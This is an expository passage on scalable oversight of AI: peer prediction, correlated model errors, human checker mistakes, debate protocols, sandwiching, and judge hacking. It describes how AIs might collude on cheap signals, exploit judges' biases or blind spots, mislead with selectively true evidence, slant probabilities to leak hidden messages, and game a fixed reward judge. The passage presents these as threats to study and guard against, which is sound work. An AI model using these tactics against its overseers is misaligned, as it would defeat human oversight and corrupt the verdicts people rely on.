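Some scoring rules rely only on the reports and need no prior knowledge of how they are distributed. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that if the truth takes effort to find and another signal is free, every such rule has situations in which all the reporters do better with the free signal. The paper's example is students who grade one another's essays by length or grammar.

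Experiments with people have had mixed results. Gao and colleagues cite three in which people reported truthfully under such rules and one in which they colluded. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants could see what each combination of reports would pay. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid more, and were less honest than people who had no incentive to tell the truth.

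Gao and colleagues propose comparing some reports with a trusted source. Suppose a doctor can open and check some of the files and is always right. A checked AI scores its agreement with the doctor minus the agreement expected by chance, which averages 30 points for an honest AI and zero for one that goes by length. Suppose also that the effort of reading a file properly is equivalent to losing 3 points. If unchecked reports all get the same fixed reward, an AI does better by being honest once the doctor checks more than 10% of files. If unchecked reports get a peer-prediction score instead, the doctor has to check almost 49% before the AIs do better by all being honest than by all using length. Gao and colleagues prove that, for all the peer-prediction rules of this kind they knew of, adding peer prediction never reduces the number of checks needed under natural conditions. An overseer who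 can get even a few trusted answers may do better to reward AIs on those alone.

### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

The evidence strongly suggests that language models' errors are not independent. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 language models in its sample answered wrongly. Each question had nine wrong options, yet all 37 models chose the same one on one question, and 36 did on six others.

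*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more errors in common. In line with what Goel and colleagues found, so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

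Larger panels help less than their size suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Nine such judges provide as much information as about 2.2 independent ones, by the standard formula 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39). Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. The majority was right on 72% of items, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people, so some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

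With a correlation of 0.39, the two AIs in the patient-file example would still each be right 80% of the time, but they would both be wrong about 10.2% of the files instead of 4%, and would agree on 80.5% instead of 68%. Their score would rise from 18 points to 30.5, although neither had become more accurate. The share of their agreed answers that are wrong would rise from 5.9% to 12.7%.

Choosing AIs from different developers is a common precaution, but it may achieve little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models on true and false claims. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept the same false claim at the rate

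p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With one way of reading the models' internal activity, the average correlation was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, this difference would lower the rate at which both accept the same false claim from 9.8% to 8.2%. Reducing each model's error rate from 20% to 15%, with the correlation still at 0.36, would lower it to 6.8%. The measured drop from mixing families was smaller, from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the models the rate rose slightly. A more accurate second AI is therefore often a better choice than one from a different family, unless the one from a different family can distinguish cases that the first AI confuses.

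Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing any answers. The overseer asks each AI about a claim and its opposite, in separate questions. If both AIs accept both statements, they must both have accepted the false one. Suppose two AIs both accept the false statement in ten pairs. If they also both accept the true statement in six of those pairs, the overseer can be certain of at least six shared errors. Across three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of what two models jointly accepted was false, and this test could certify 2% to 11%.

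In the other four pairs, at least one AI accepts the false statement and rejects the true one. Without an outside source, the overseer can't tell this from a correct answer. Models that answer more consistently produce fewer contradictions, so a pair of AIs can pass this test perfectly while agreeing on many false claims.

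## Allowing for the human checker's own mistakes

When several AIs agree but may all share the same mistake, we can ask a person. Most theorems about oversight treat the person's answer as correct by definition, but a real pharmacologist misreads tables, gets tired and has blind spots. Even rare mistakes can make a protocol fail if it doesn't allow for them. In the three-round debate about 99 papers, which uses the protocol of Li and colleagues, an honest prover had to win 293 runs in a row, each ending with one human judgment. If the judge gets 2% of these judgments wrong at random, the honest prover wins all 293 only 0.3% of the time.

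Random mistakes vary from one attempt to the next, so repeating a check can correct them. Systematic mistakes recur whenever the same kind of question comes up, and colleagues with the same training may make them too. These systematic mistakes do more damage because an AI can learn to exploit them.

### Keeping score of passed checks

Zhang and colleagues prove guarantees for a person who sometimes carries out a check incorrectly. She examines one fixed claim in a series of rounds, and three numbers describe each round:

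- q is the highest chance that a false claim passes when she carries out the check correctly, whatever the AI replies. For Freivalds' check of a matrix product, q is 1/2.
- c is the lowest chance that she carries out the check correctly.
- a is the lowest chance that an honest AI's reply is good enough for a true claim to pass.

Suppose the human checker carries out each check correctly with probability c, and a false claim passes a correctly done check with probability at most q. In the worst case, a false claim passes whenever she makes a mistake, so it passes a round with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). If q is 1/2 and she carries out 98% of checks correctly, this bound is 0.51.

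The checker starts with a score of 1 and divides it by 0.51 after each passed check, which nearly doubles it. She accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest chance of false acceptance she will tolerate. She rejects it if any check fails or if she runs out of time first. If δ is 1%, she needs a score of 100. Six passes give 57 and seven give 111, so she accepts after seven.

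The two theorems are:

- Soundness: if the claim is false, the chance that she ever accepts it is at most δ, whatever the AI does.
- Completeness: if the claim is true, the AI is honest and K passed checks are enough to reach the threshold in the time available, she accepts with probability at least the product of a × c over those K rounds.

When the claim is false, the score behaves like a gambler's money in a game that doesn't favour her. Each round multiplies the score by 1/0.51 with probability at most 0.51 and otherwise reduces it to zero, so on average it doesn't grow. A gambler who starts with one dollar has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 dollars, no matter how she decides when to stop.

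Neither theorem assumes the rounds are independent. The AI may adapt its replies, and the checker may tire, as long as the three numbers remain valid in each round given everything that came before.

### More checks also reject more true claims

Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to get through, but it also gives the checker another chance to reject a true one by mistake. The table shows both effects when q is 1/2 and the honest AI always replies adequately.

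| Passed checks required | False claims accepted, 2% mistakes | True claims accepted, 2% mistakes | False claims accepted, 1.3% mistakes | True claims accepted, 1.3% mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | at most 1.8% | at least 88.6% | at most 1.7% | at least 92.4% |
| 7 | at most 0.9% | at least 86.8% | at most 0.9% | at least 91.2% |
| 8 | at most 0.5% | at least 85.1% | at most 0.4% | at least 90.1% |

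Suppose the hospital wants to accept at most 1% of false claims and reject at most 10% of true ones. If she makes mistakes on 2% of checks, no number of checks guarantees both. She needs seven passes to meet the first target, but she can be sure of meeting the second only with five or fewer checks. If she makes mistakes on 1.3% of checks, requiring seven or eight passes meets both targets. If 1% of the honest AI's replies are also inadequate, the guaranteed acceptance rate for true claims after seven checks falls from 91% to 85%.

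The hospital can avoid much of this trade-off by asking a colleague to repeat any check that fails, and rejecting the claim only if the colleague's check fails too. This isn't part of the published protocol, but the same arithmetic applies. If both people make mistakes on 2% of checks, independently of each other, a false claim passes each round with probability at most 0.52. If the hospital requires eight passes, a false claim is accepted at most about 0.5% of the time, and a true claim more than 99% of the time. The gain disappears if the colleague tends to make the same mistakes.

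### When each check reveals little

The conference organiser's task shows how badly this approach can do when errors are rare. An AI has drawn up a timetable of ten sessions, and the organiser lists 100 requirements for it. Ten are that each session suits the availability of its speakers and room. The other 90 are that each of the 45 pairs of sessions avoids a clash of speakers and a clash of rooms. In each round she picks a requirement at random and checks the AI's reply against the original records.

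Suppose the timetable puts a speaker called Lee in a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. If the checker draws the requirement that Lee's sessions not overlap and compares the times correctly, the check fails whatever the AI says. But if this is the only clash, she has just a 1% chance of drawing it, so q is 0.99. If she compares times correctly 90% of the time and wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a faulty timetable, she needs 332 passed checks. A correct timetable has practically no chance of passing that many, because she would almost certainly make a mistake on at least one.

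Even an organiser who never made mistakes would need 299 passes, so she would do better to go through all 100 requirements once and recheck any that seem to fail. She may also want to follow up anything suspicious in the AI's replies. Zhang and colleagues allow this, but only the random draws have a known chance of finding a clash. If one round in five is a random draw and she follows her hunches in the rest, the number of passes rises to 1,663. She may find the clash much sooner by following her hunches, but an AI could also lead her away from it, so the theorem counts only the random rounds.

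### Several small checks or one large one

A check can be exact in principle but too large for a person to carry out reliably. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways to check the product of two 20 × 20 matrices, both using the same total effort. The checker can multiply the matrices directly or run Freivalds' check five times. The targets are to accept at most 5% of false products and at least 90% of true ones.

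| Method | False products accepted | True products accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Direct multiplication | at most 6.2% | at least 93.8% |
| Five runs of Freivalds' check | at most 3.3% | at least 91.1% |

Direct multiplication misses the first target because a mistake anywhere in it might hide an error in the product. The five small checks meet both targets because a false product is accepted only if it passes all five. Four checks would accept up to 6.5% of false products, and six would no longer guarantee that 90% of true ones pass.

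Splitting one large check into five small ones has two drawbacks. Each small check gets only a fifth of the effort, and an honest answer has to pass all five. Each small check therefore has to be about 99% reliable, while the large one needs only 95%. Splitting helps only if it makes each check easy enough to outweigh both drawbacks. In the model, reliability rises with effort and expertise and falls exponentially with cognitive load, the amount a person has to keep in mind. Experts cope better with heavy loads, so they may not need to split the task.

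Zhang and colleagues chose the loads in this example for illustration. With half the assumed load, direct multiplication meets both targets, accepting at most 3.4% of false products and at least 96.6% of true ones. Nobody has yet measured how reliably people carry out such checks, so the example shows that splitting can help but not when it will.

It is also hard to establish c, because it has to hold for every reply the AI could give. Suppose the checker is right 98% of the time on average but only 80% of the time when the figures appear in one particular layout. An AI that always uses this layout raises the chance that a false claim passes from 0.51 to 0.60 per round. If a claim must pass seven rounds, 2.8% of false claims get through, three times as many as she planned for. Zhang and colleagues accept that an average over people or tasks is not evidence for such a bound.

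### Tolerating mistakes in unknown places

Systematic mistakes are harder to plan for because nobody knows in advance which questions cause them. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list five bottlenecks in human supervision, including biased judgment, limited attention and limited expertise. Bowkis and colleagues point out that whole scientific fields have rejected well-supported ideas, and that science has usually recovered because later work exposed the mistake. But a developer who wrongly concludes that an AI is safe may release it before anyone discovers the error.

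A robust conclusion offers some protection, because it survives the pharmacologist's mistakes as well as false answers from the AI. But the drug report's conclusion may depend on the forty unfavourable trials. If those trials share a feature that pharmacologists have learned to distrust for no good reason, her honest mistakes alone would produce the wrong result.

In 2025 the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute proposed a way to build this kind of tolerance into debate. It assumes that people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which. The debate then follows these rules:

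1. Before the debate, the critic settles on a rule that picks out questions on which people may be wrong.
2. The overseer tries the rule on a random sample of questions, to make sure that it picks out no more than a fraction ε.
3. Whenever the debate reaches one of the chosen questions, the critic can replace the human's answer with any other.

If both AIs have unlimited computing power, the prover can win exactly when it has an argument that survives any set of human mistakes of this size. The critic can't write out its rule for every possible question, so the overseer asks a copy of the critic, saved at the start, each question and resets the copy each time. But the copy has to predict which questions will matter in a debate that hasn't happened yet, which may be very hard.

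A more basic difficulty is that a checker's error rate depends on which questions they are asked. Suppose pharmacologists always misjudge trials that stopped early, but only one in 2,000 of the questions they normally face concerns such a trial. If they judge everything else correctly, they are right about 99.95% of ordinary questions. But if a dishonest prover learns to steer every debate towards trials that stopped early, the pharmacologists will be wrong every time.

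The developer could run the trained AIs, collect the questions that their debates actually reach, and measure how often human judges get them wrong. But these may be strange questions on which people have no track record, and further training could change which questions come up. To estimate the error rate, the developer could give a sample of the questions to specialists with much more time and compare their answers with those of the usual judges. This misses any mistakes that the specialists share with the judges.

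The tolerance can also be too large. If ε is 1% of all medical questions, and questions about the migraine drug make up less than 1%, the critic can change the answer to every question about the drug. No honest prover could then defend any claim about the drug. If ε is 1% of the report's own 10,000 questions, the critic can change only 100 answers, and a 5%-robust conclusion still holds.

The institute's team suggests that developers might choose ε by trial, raising it until the debates stop producing useful work and then lowering it a little. That would show how large ε can be while the debates remain useful, but not whether it is large enough to allow for the mistakes people really make.

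### Debaters that exploit how judges think

Do judges really have habits that a debater could exploit? Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with detective stories whose culprit they knew. In each debate, one AI accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, and the researchers told both to use only facts from the story. They then rewrote one side's later speeches to use one of four techniques:

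- anchoring, which keeps the judge attached to an early impression
- logical fallacies
- professional-sounding jargon
- greater length

Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2 points. The right and wrong sides used them equally, so the shift was unrelated to who was guilty. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone. The study therefore supports an effect of the techniques as a group but doesn't show which of them work.

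Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Overall, they did little better than chance, so the techniques seem to have mattered more than the truth in these debates. The effect of speaking order is uncertain because the study used only four stories. The truthful side always spoke first in two and second in the other two, so differences between the stories could have produced the same pattern.

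Liu and colleagues also made the debates difficult on purpose. The innocent suspect was the one earlier readers of the story had suspected most, and the researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way. Training that rewards an AI for winning would select persuasive speeches in a similar way. However, the debaters in this study were told which techniques to use, and the researchers didn't test whether an AI would learn those techniques through training.

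Only 30% of participants could say which side had used a technique. Those who could chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. The researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, so people may have found fault with the side they had already rejected, and the difference doesn't show that warning judges would help. Judges who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for judges who gave other explanations, but this is also only a correlation. Liu and colleagues suggest testing checklists that make judges assess the evidence and the logic before choosing a winner.

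These judges read and weighed whole speeches. In the theoretical protocols, the judge settles one small question, such as whether trial 312 lasted six weeks, so rhetoric has much less chance to sway the ruling. A hospital that uses debate can get some of the same protection by asking the judge to rule only on the disputed fact and using a fixed procedure to determine what follows from that ruling.

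### Checking an answer after seeing it

An overseer can also be biased just by knowing the AI's answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave people difficult questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. In their main experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 two-choice questions. They saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knew that it was usually right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to help them check its answer.

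GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. After their research, the freelancers were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it, so they did no better than if they had accepted every answer. The research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. This happened even in a second group who earned $15 for every correct answer.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Some of it may also be because the evidence online was sometimes misleading or too hard to follow, since a comparison group of ten people who never saw GPT-4's answers also got 27% of the questions wrong. But the two best people in that group scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had seen the AI's answers.

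An earlier experiment with 192 people gave a more hopeful result. Before questioning an AI, half of them read its arguments for both possible answers. This didn't improve their accuracy overall, but they did better on the questions the AI got wrong, where an overseer is most useful.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 study in which people with an AI assistant had outperformed both the AI and people working alone. They suggest that much of the gain on factual questions may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the AI's. This works as long as people know things the AI doesn't, but it gives them no way to catch the AI's mistakes on anything else.

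People can become worse at catching an AI's mistakes even when their overall accuracy holds steady. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions related to AI oversight. Working without help, committees of three correctly answered 36.7% of the questions that an AI model got wrong. When they saw three candidate answers from that model, this fell to 20.6%, while their accuracy over all the questions barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. With another kind of assistance, overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but the committees still corrected far fewer of the AI's errors than they did without help. The comparison doesn't prove that the assistance caused the drop, but the drop occurred with both kinds.

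A pharmacologist who samples rows from the drug report can avoid this problem with little effort by answering each question before she sees what the AI recorded. A program can then compare the answers. Knowing the report's conclusion may still influence her. Recchia and colleagues call this an implicit consultancy effect, because a judge who can guess the AI's position may lean towards it before any check begins. For a single row, a colleague who hasn't seen the report can answer just as well.

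### Misleading with true statements

An AI can mislead its overseer even if everything it says is true and the overseer reaches the right verdict. In an example from *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026), two AIs debate whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the AI that says so wins. But that AI can choose evidence that also suggests the damage came from neglected maintenance, a question nobody asked it to settle and nobody checks.

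This could happen with the drug report too. Suppose 100 rejected trials each have two real flaws: they were too short, and the manufacturer paid for them. If the AI always cites the funding, every rejection is correct and every spot check passes. But the pharmacologist may conclude that the manufacturer's trials can't be trusted, and let that belief affect her next decision. She would have a different impression of the same trials if the AI had always cited their length.

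Holland and colleagues show how such a slant can build up in the version of doubly-efficient debate that handles random answers. The prover states a probability at every step, and the critic objects only if it is clearly wrong, so the prover can shift each probability slightly in a direction that depends on its hidden message. In the most favourable case for the judge, shifts below 1/2,400 hardly affect who wins. But the information they carry grows in proportion to the number of steps, so a long enough debate could reveal the whole message.

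To counter this, Holland and colleagues let the critic also object to the average shift over many recent steps. Averaging tends to cancel random errors but not a constant slant, so an average over 100 steps can expose a slant ten times smaller than a single step can. The judge has to do much more work to settle such an objection, and an AI that varied the direction of its slant might still escape detection.

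The theorem measures how much a debate reveals about a hidden message, not whether anyone comes to believe something false. It does show that a guarantee about the verdict does not cover the other beliefs an overseer forms from the debate. For the drug report, the hospital can remove much of the AI's freedom by deciding in advance what the AI must report, such as every flaw in each trial rather than one flaw the AI chooses.

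### What a jury can and cannot correct

Asking more people is an old remedy for individual mistakes. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that a larger jury is more likely to reach the right majority verdict if the jurors' mistakes are independent and each juror has the same better-than-even chance of being right. The probability of a right verdict approaches certainty as the jury grows. If each juror is more likely to be wrong than right, a larger jury does worse.

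| Jurors | Each right 80% of the time | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 90% | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 99% | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | almost 100% | 98% | 2% |

The theorem applies to each question separately, so high average accuracy doesn't guarantee that a jury will do well on every question. Suppose pharmacologists share a blind spot that affects a tenth of questions. Each is right 30% of the time on those questions and 90% of the time on the rest. One pharmacologist is then right 84% of the time overall, and a jury of eleven is right about 91% of the time. On the blind-spot questions, though, the jury is right only 8% of the time. It is therefore much less likely than a single judge to catch an AI that steers towards those questions.

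A modest bias can also reduce a jury's accuracy much more than a single judge's. Suppose each juror would normally be right 55% of the time, and a debater's rhetoric lowers this by 8.6 points, the average shift that Liu and colleagues measured. A single judge goes from slightly better than chance to slightly worse. The accuracy of a jury of 101 falls from 84% to 23%, because the shift pushes every juror in the same direction.

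Jurors therefore need to differ in what they tend to get wrong. It helps to choose people with different training, vary which side of a debate each juror sees first, and collect every vote before jurors discuss the case. AIs can add some variety too. Shi and colleagues found that the errors of human committees and an AI had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 for two AIs. But the benefit depends on people voting without the AI's help, since assisted committees repeated more of its mistakes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is among the first studies to try several judges per debate, including a mix of people and AIs.

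When mistakes are random, a jury can add very little work, because most checks don't need one. In the debate with 293 runs, one person can judge each run, and four colleagues can review only the runs that person decides against the prover. The majority of the five then decides. If each of them makes independent mistakes on 2% of questions, an honest prover wins every run almost 99% of the time, compared with 0.3% with a single judge. This takes about 23 extra judgments, and the chance of catching a dishonest prover stays at about 99%.

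These reviews would never expose an overly lenient judge, because nobody rechecks the runs the prover wins. The colleagues should therefore also judge a random sample of those runs, without knowing the original rulings.

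## Testing the arrangement before and during use

The hospital can find out how lenient its judges are only if someone later learns the right answers. To test an overseer on questions where she needs help, researchers use ones that she can't answer but an expert can.

### Sandwiching

Sandwiching tests an oversight protocol by having non-experts use it to judge an AI's answers. Experts give no help until the end, when they grade the verdicts. Ajeya Cotra proposed the idea in 2021, and the name refers to the AI's ability, which lies between that of the non-experts and the experts. If the non-experts' verdicts come close to the experts', the protocol has made up for skill that the non-experts lack.

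Suppose newly qualified pharmacists judge 200 of the AI's findings about migraine trials, and a panel of specialists then grades the same findings. The pharmacists agree with the panel on 60% of findings working alone and 75% using the protocol. A single specialist agrees with the panel on 90%. The protocol has therefore closed half of the 30-point gap between the unaided pharmacists and the specialist. Experimenters call this fraction the performance gap recovered.

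But if the AI is right on 80% of the findings, the pharmacists would have done better to accept all of them. The hospital also needs to know how many of the AI's wrong findings the pharmacists caught, because that number can drop without a drop in overall accuracy, as it did in Shi and colleagues' experiment.

### Early experiments with debate

Most early tests of debate used reading comprehension. The judge had to decide which answer was right to a question about a long story that only the debaters could read. Debates of one or two turns didn't help the judge much, but in 2023 and 2024 researchers found settings in which debate beat consultancy.

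Debate's advantage shrank when the judge could see the same material as the debaters. In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic problems that an AI judge could see in full. Debate did only slightly better than consultancy, and little better than letting the judge answer alone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, take this pattern as a sign that some of the earlier gains came from debaters supplying evidence the judge lacked, rather than from better checking. A pharmacologist who already has every trial file can't expect the gains that come from being shown new evidence.

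### Five pairings of debater and judge

Elasky and colleagues then looked for conditions under which debate helps a judge who can see everything. They used 976 competitive-programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into another. In debate, one AI, the proposer, answers the problem and argues for its answer. A critic, which isn't assigned a side, says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker AI judge decides whether the answer is correct. In consultancy, the judge hears only from the proposer.

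The researchers measured the judge's performance by macro-F1, because a judge that always gives the same verdict can score high on plain accuracy. F1 for the verdict "correct" combines the share of answers judged correct that really were correct with the share of correct answers that the judge recognised. Macro-F1 is the average of this figure and the equivalent figure for "incorrect". If 74% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 74% but a macro-F1 of 43%.

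In the table, the last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem for itself when it reached a right verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy (points) | Judge checks for itself, consultancy | Judge checks for itself, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
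| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first gain depends partly on the wording of the judge's instructions. With simpler wording, it fell to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the more reliable estimate. The gains in the last two rows are too small to distinguish from zero.

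In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than under consultancy, and rejected right ones about as often. For training, accepting fewer wrong answers is more useful than rejecting fewer right ones, because an AI rewarded for a wrong answer learns to give more like it.

Two conditions held in all three of these pairings. First, the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when given only the problem and the answer. By contrast, the critic in the gpt-oss pairing was slightly worse than the judge, and in the last pairing it was only 0.7 points better. Second, the judge treated the critic's statement as a claim to check. The gpt-oss judge mostly stopped checking once it had a critic, and summarised the objection as if it were testimony.

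The stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them in every pairing, including the two where debate did nothing, so this advantage did not predict whether debate would help. Its size doesn't matter when the judge can check answers just as well alone.

Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. In the three successful pairings, a judge that saw only the answer and the critic's first statement reached the same verdict as in the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. Adding a second consultant to match debate's extra computing didn't close the gap with debate on the code problems. A single independent critique may therefore be enough for a one-off verdict.

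### Testing the critic and the judge beforehand

Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the critic and the judge on one's own questions before relying on debate. They also warn that five pairings are too few to establish a law, though they can support a hypothesis. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either condition would be enough alone. The successful pairings were also the most capable, so general ability may explain part of the difference.

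The hospital could run the test as follows:

1. Collect findings that specialists have already settled, including plenty that the AI got wrong.
2. Have the judge rule on each finding with only the finding and the trial's file.
3. Ask the critic, separately, whether it agrees with each finding.
4. Show the critic's statements to a second judge of the same kind, or to a fresh copy if the judge is an AI, and ask for a ruling with reasons.

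Suppose 140 of 200 findings are right and 60 are wrong. The judge and the critic each accept 126 of the right ones, but the judge also accepts 36 of the wrong ones and the critic only 18. The judge's macro-F1 is 66% and the critic's is 81%, so the critic could help the judge. The critic rejects 70% of the wrong findings and the judge 40%, a lead of 30 percentage points with a margin of error of about 17. A lead of 10 points in a sample this small could easily be due to chance.

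The written reasons from step 4 show whether the judge went back to the file. The hospital can also plant a few false objections to correct findings. A judge who checks will dismiss most of these objections, while one who trusts the critic will reject the findings.

A critic can pass this test without being honest. In the three successful pairings, the judge's final macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's, so a critic that withheld objections would lower the judge's score too. The critics in the experiment had no incentive to withhold them. Elasky and colleagues tested only AI judges and only problems that a program can grade, and they leave open whether the result holds for work that is harder to grade.

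### People as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro and colleagues tested people and AIs as judges of debates. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Each judge chose between two statements, read two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate them, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic.

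The experiments involved 507 people in five conditions, of which debate with a single judge was one.

| Arrangement | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AIs | 50.5% | 57.1% |

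The gains from debate with one judge and from both kinds of voting were statistically significant. Consultancy made people more confident but no more accurate.

However, the debate group happened to start well below chance. If its members had guessed at random the second time, their accuracy would have risen to 50%. A little over half of the 16-point gain could therefore have come from making people doubt a false belief without convincing them of the true one. The debate group's final accuracy was 9 points higher than the consultancy group's, but with about 100 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

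The voting results suggest that juries help, but the researchers calculated the votes afterwards from judgments people had made individually. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% just before people talked to each other and 62.2% afterwards.

People's confidence after a debate also helped predict whether they were right. Across all the pooled judgments, people were right 61% of the time. When they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, they were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgments were rated that high. A hospital could accept confident verdicts and send the rest to a specialist, once it had checked that confidence predicts accuracy just as well on its own questions.

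Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. When the researchers gave the judges no false beliefs to start with, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which may be due to chance. These models probably knew many of the facts from training, so they had little to learn from a debate. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap between debater and judge is neither very small nor very large.

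Larger panels of AI judges did no better than small ones, and requiring three copies of one model to agree lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. When three copies discussed a case without having to agree, an outnumbered judge who was right switched to the majority's answer 26% of the time, compared with 18% for one who was wrong. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed models and personas, where outnumbered judges switched 19% of the time when they were right and 26% when they were wrong.

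### When expert opinion is the only standard

Sandwiching needs experts who can grade the verdicts. For some tasks, such as deciding which research proposal deserves funding, nobody finds out the right answer for years, and experts disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) introduces a test for one such task, judging AI safety research proposals.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark tests whether an AI can tell which of two proposals a researcher preferred.

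At first, two researchers comparing proposals on the same question preferred the same one 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgments in which the first researcher was strongly confident. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often one proposal could appear. They estimate 77% agreement on the 92 remaining pairs. A more conventional comparison gave 83%, but it could cover only 50 of those pairs.

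These percentages measure how often researchers agree, not how often they are right. If one proposal in each pair is better and two researchers make independent mistakes, 77% agreement means each is right 87% of the time, and 53% agreement means each is right only 62% of the time. If the researchers share any biases, their true accuracy would be lower.

Claude Fable 5 did best of the models in the August 2026 study, choosing the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. Most of the others scored too close to 50% to distinguish from chance, and each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Some models changed their stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places.

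The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. Since it scored 60% overall, it must have been right on only about a quarter of the other 18, whose proposals came from the same question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. A hospital can check for such habits without knowing the right answer, by reversing the order of the options or removing a detail that shouldn't matter.

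The *TASTE* benchmark covers the clearest pairs of proposals, in which one researcher felt sure and saw a wide difference in quality. An AI that matched the researchers on these pairs might still be no help with ordinary ones, where the researchers barely agree with each other. The researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each. A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

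Sometimes an assessor can check an AI's output against actual outcomes instead of relying on opinion. For the drug report, the hospital could ask an AI to predict the results of a trial that haven't been published yet, then compare the prediction with the results when they come out.

### Training against a judge

All of these tests measure a judge on answers from an AI that was not trained on that judge's verdicts. When a developer uses the verdicts as rewards, the AI gets thousands of chances to learn what the judge will accept. In the software-installation examples, training went wrong because the human saw only part of what had happened, but a judge who sees the whole answer can also have weaknesses that an AI could find.

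Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small language models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school-level arithmetic problems. The reward came from a second model, the judge, which assessed whether the final answer was right from the problem and the solution, without access to the correct answer. The judge stayed the same throughout training. The study covered twelve combinations of trained model and judge, and tested accuracy on 200 problems that the models hadn't trained on.

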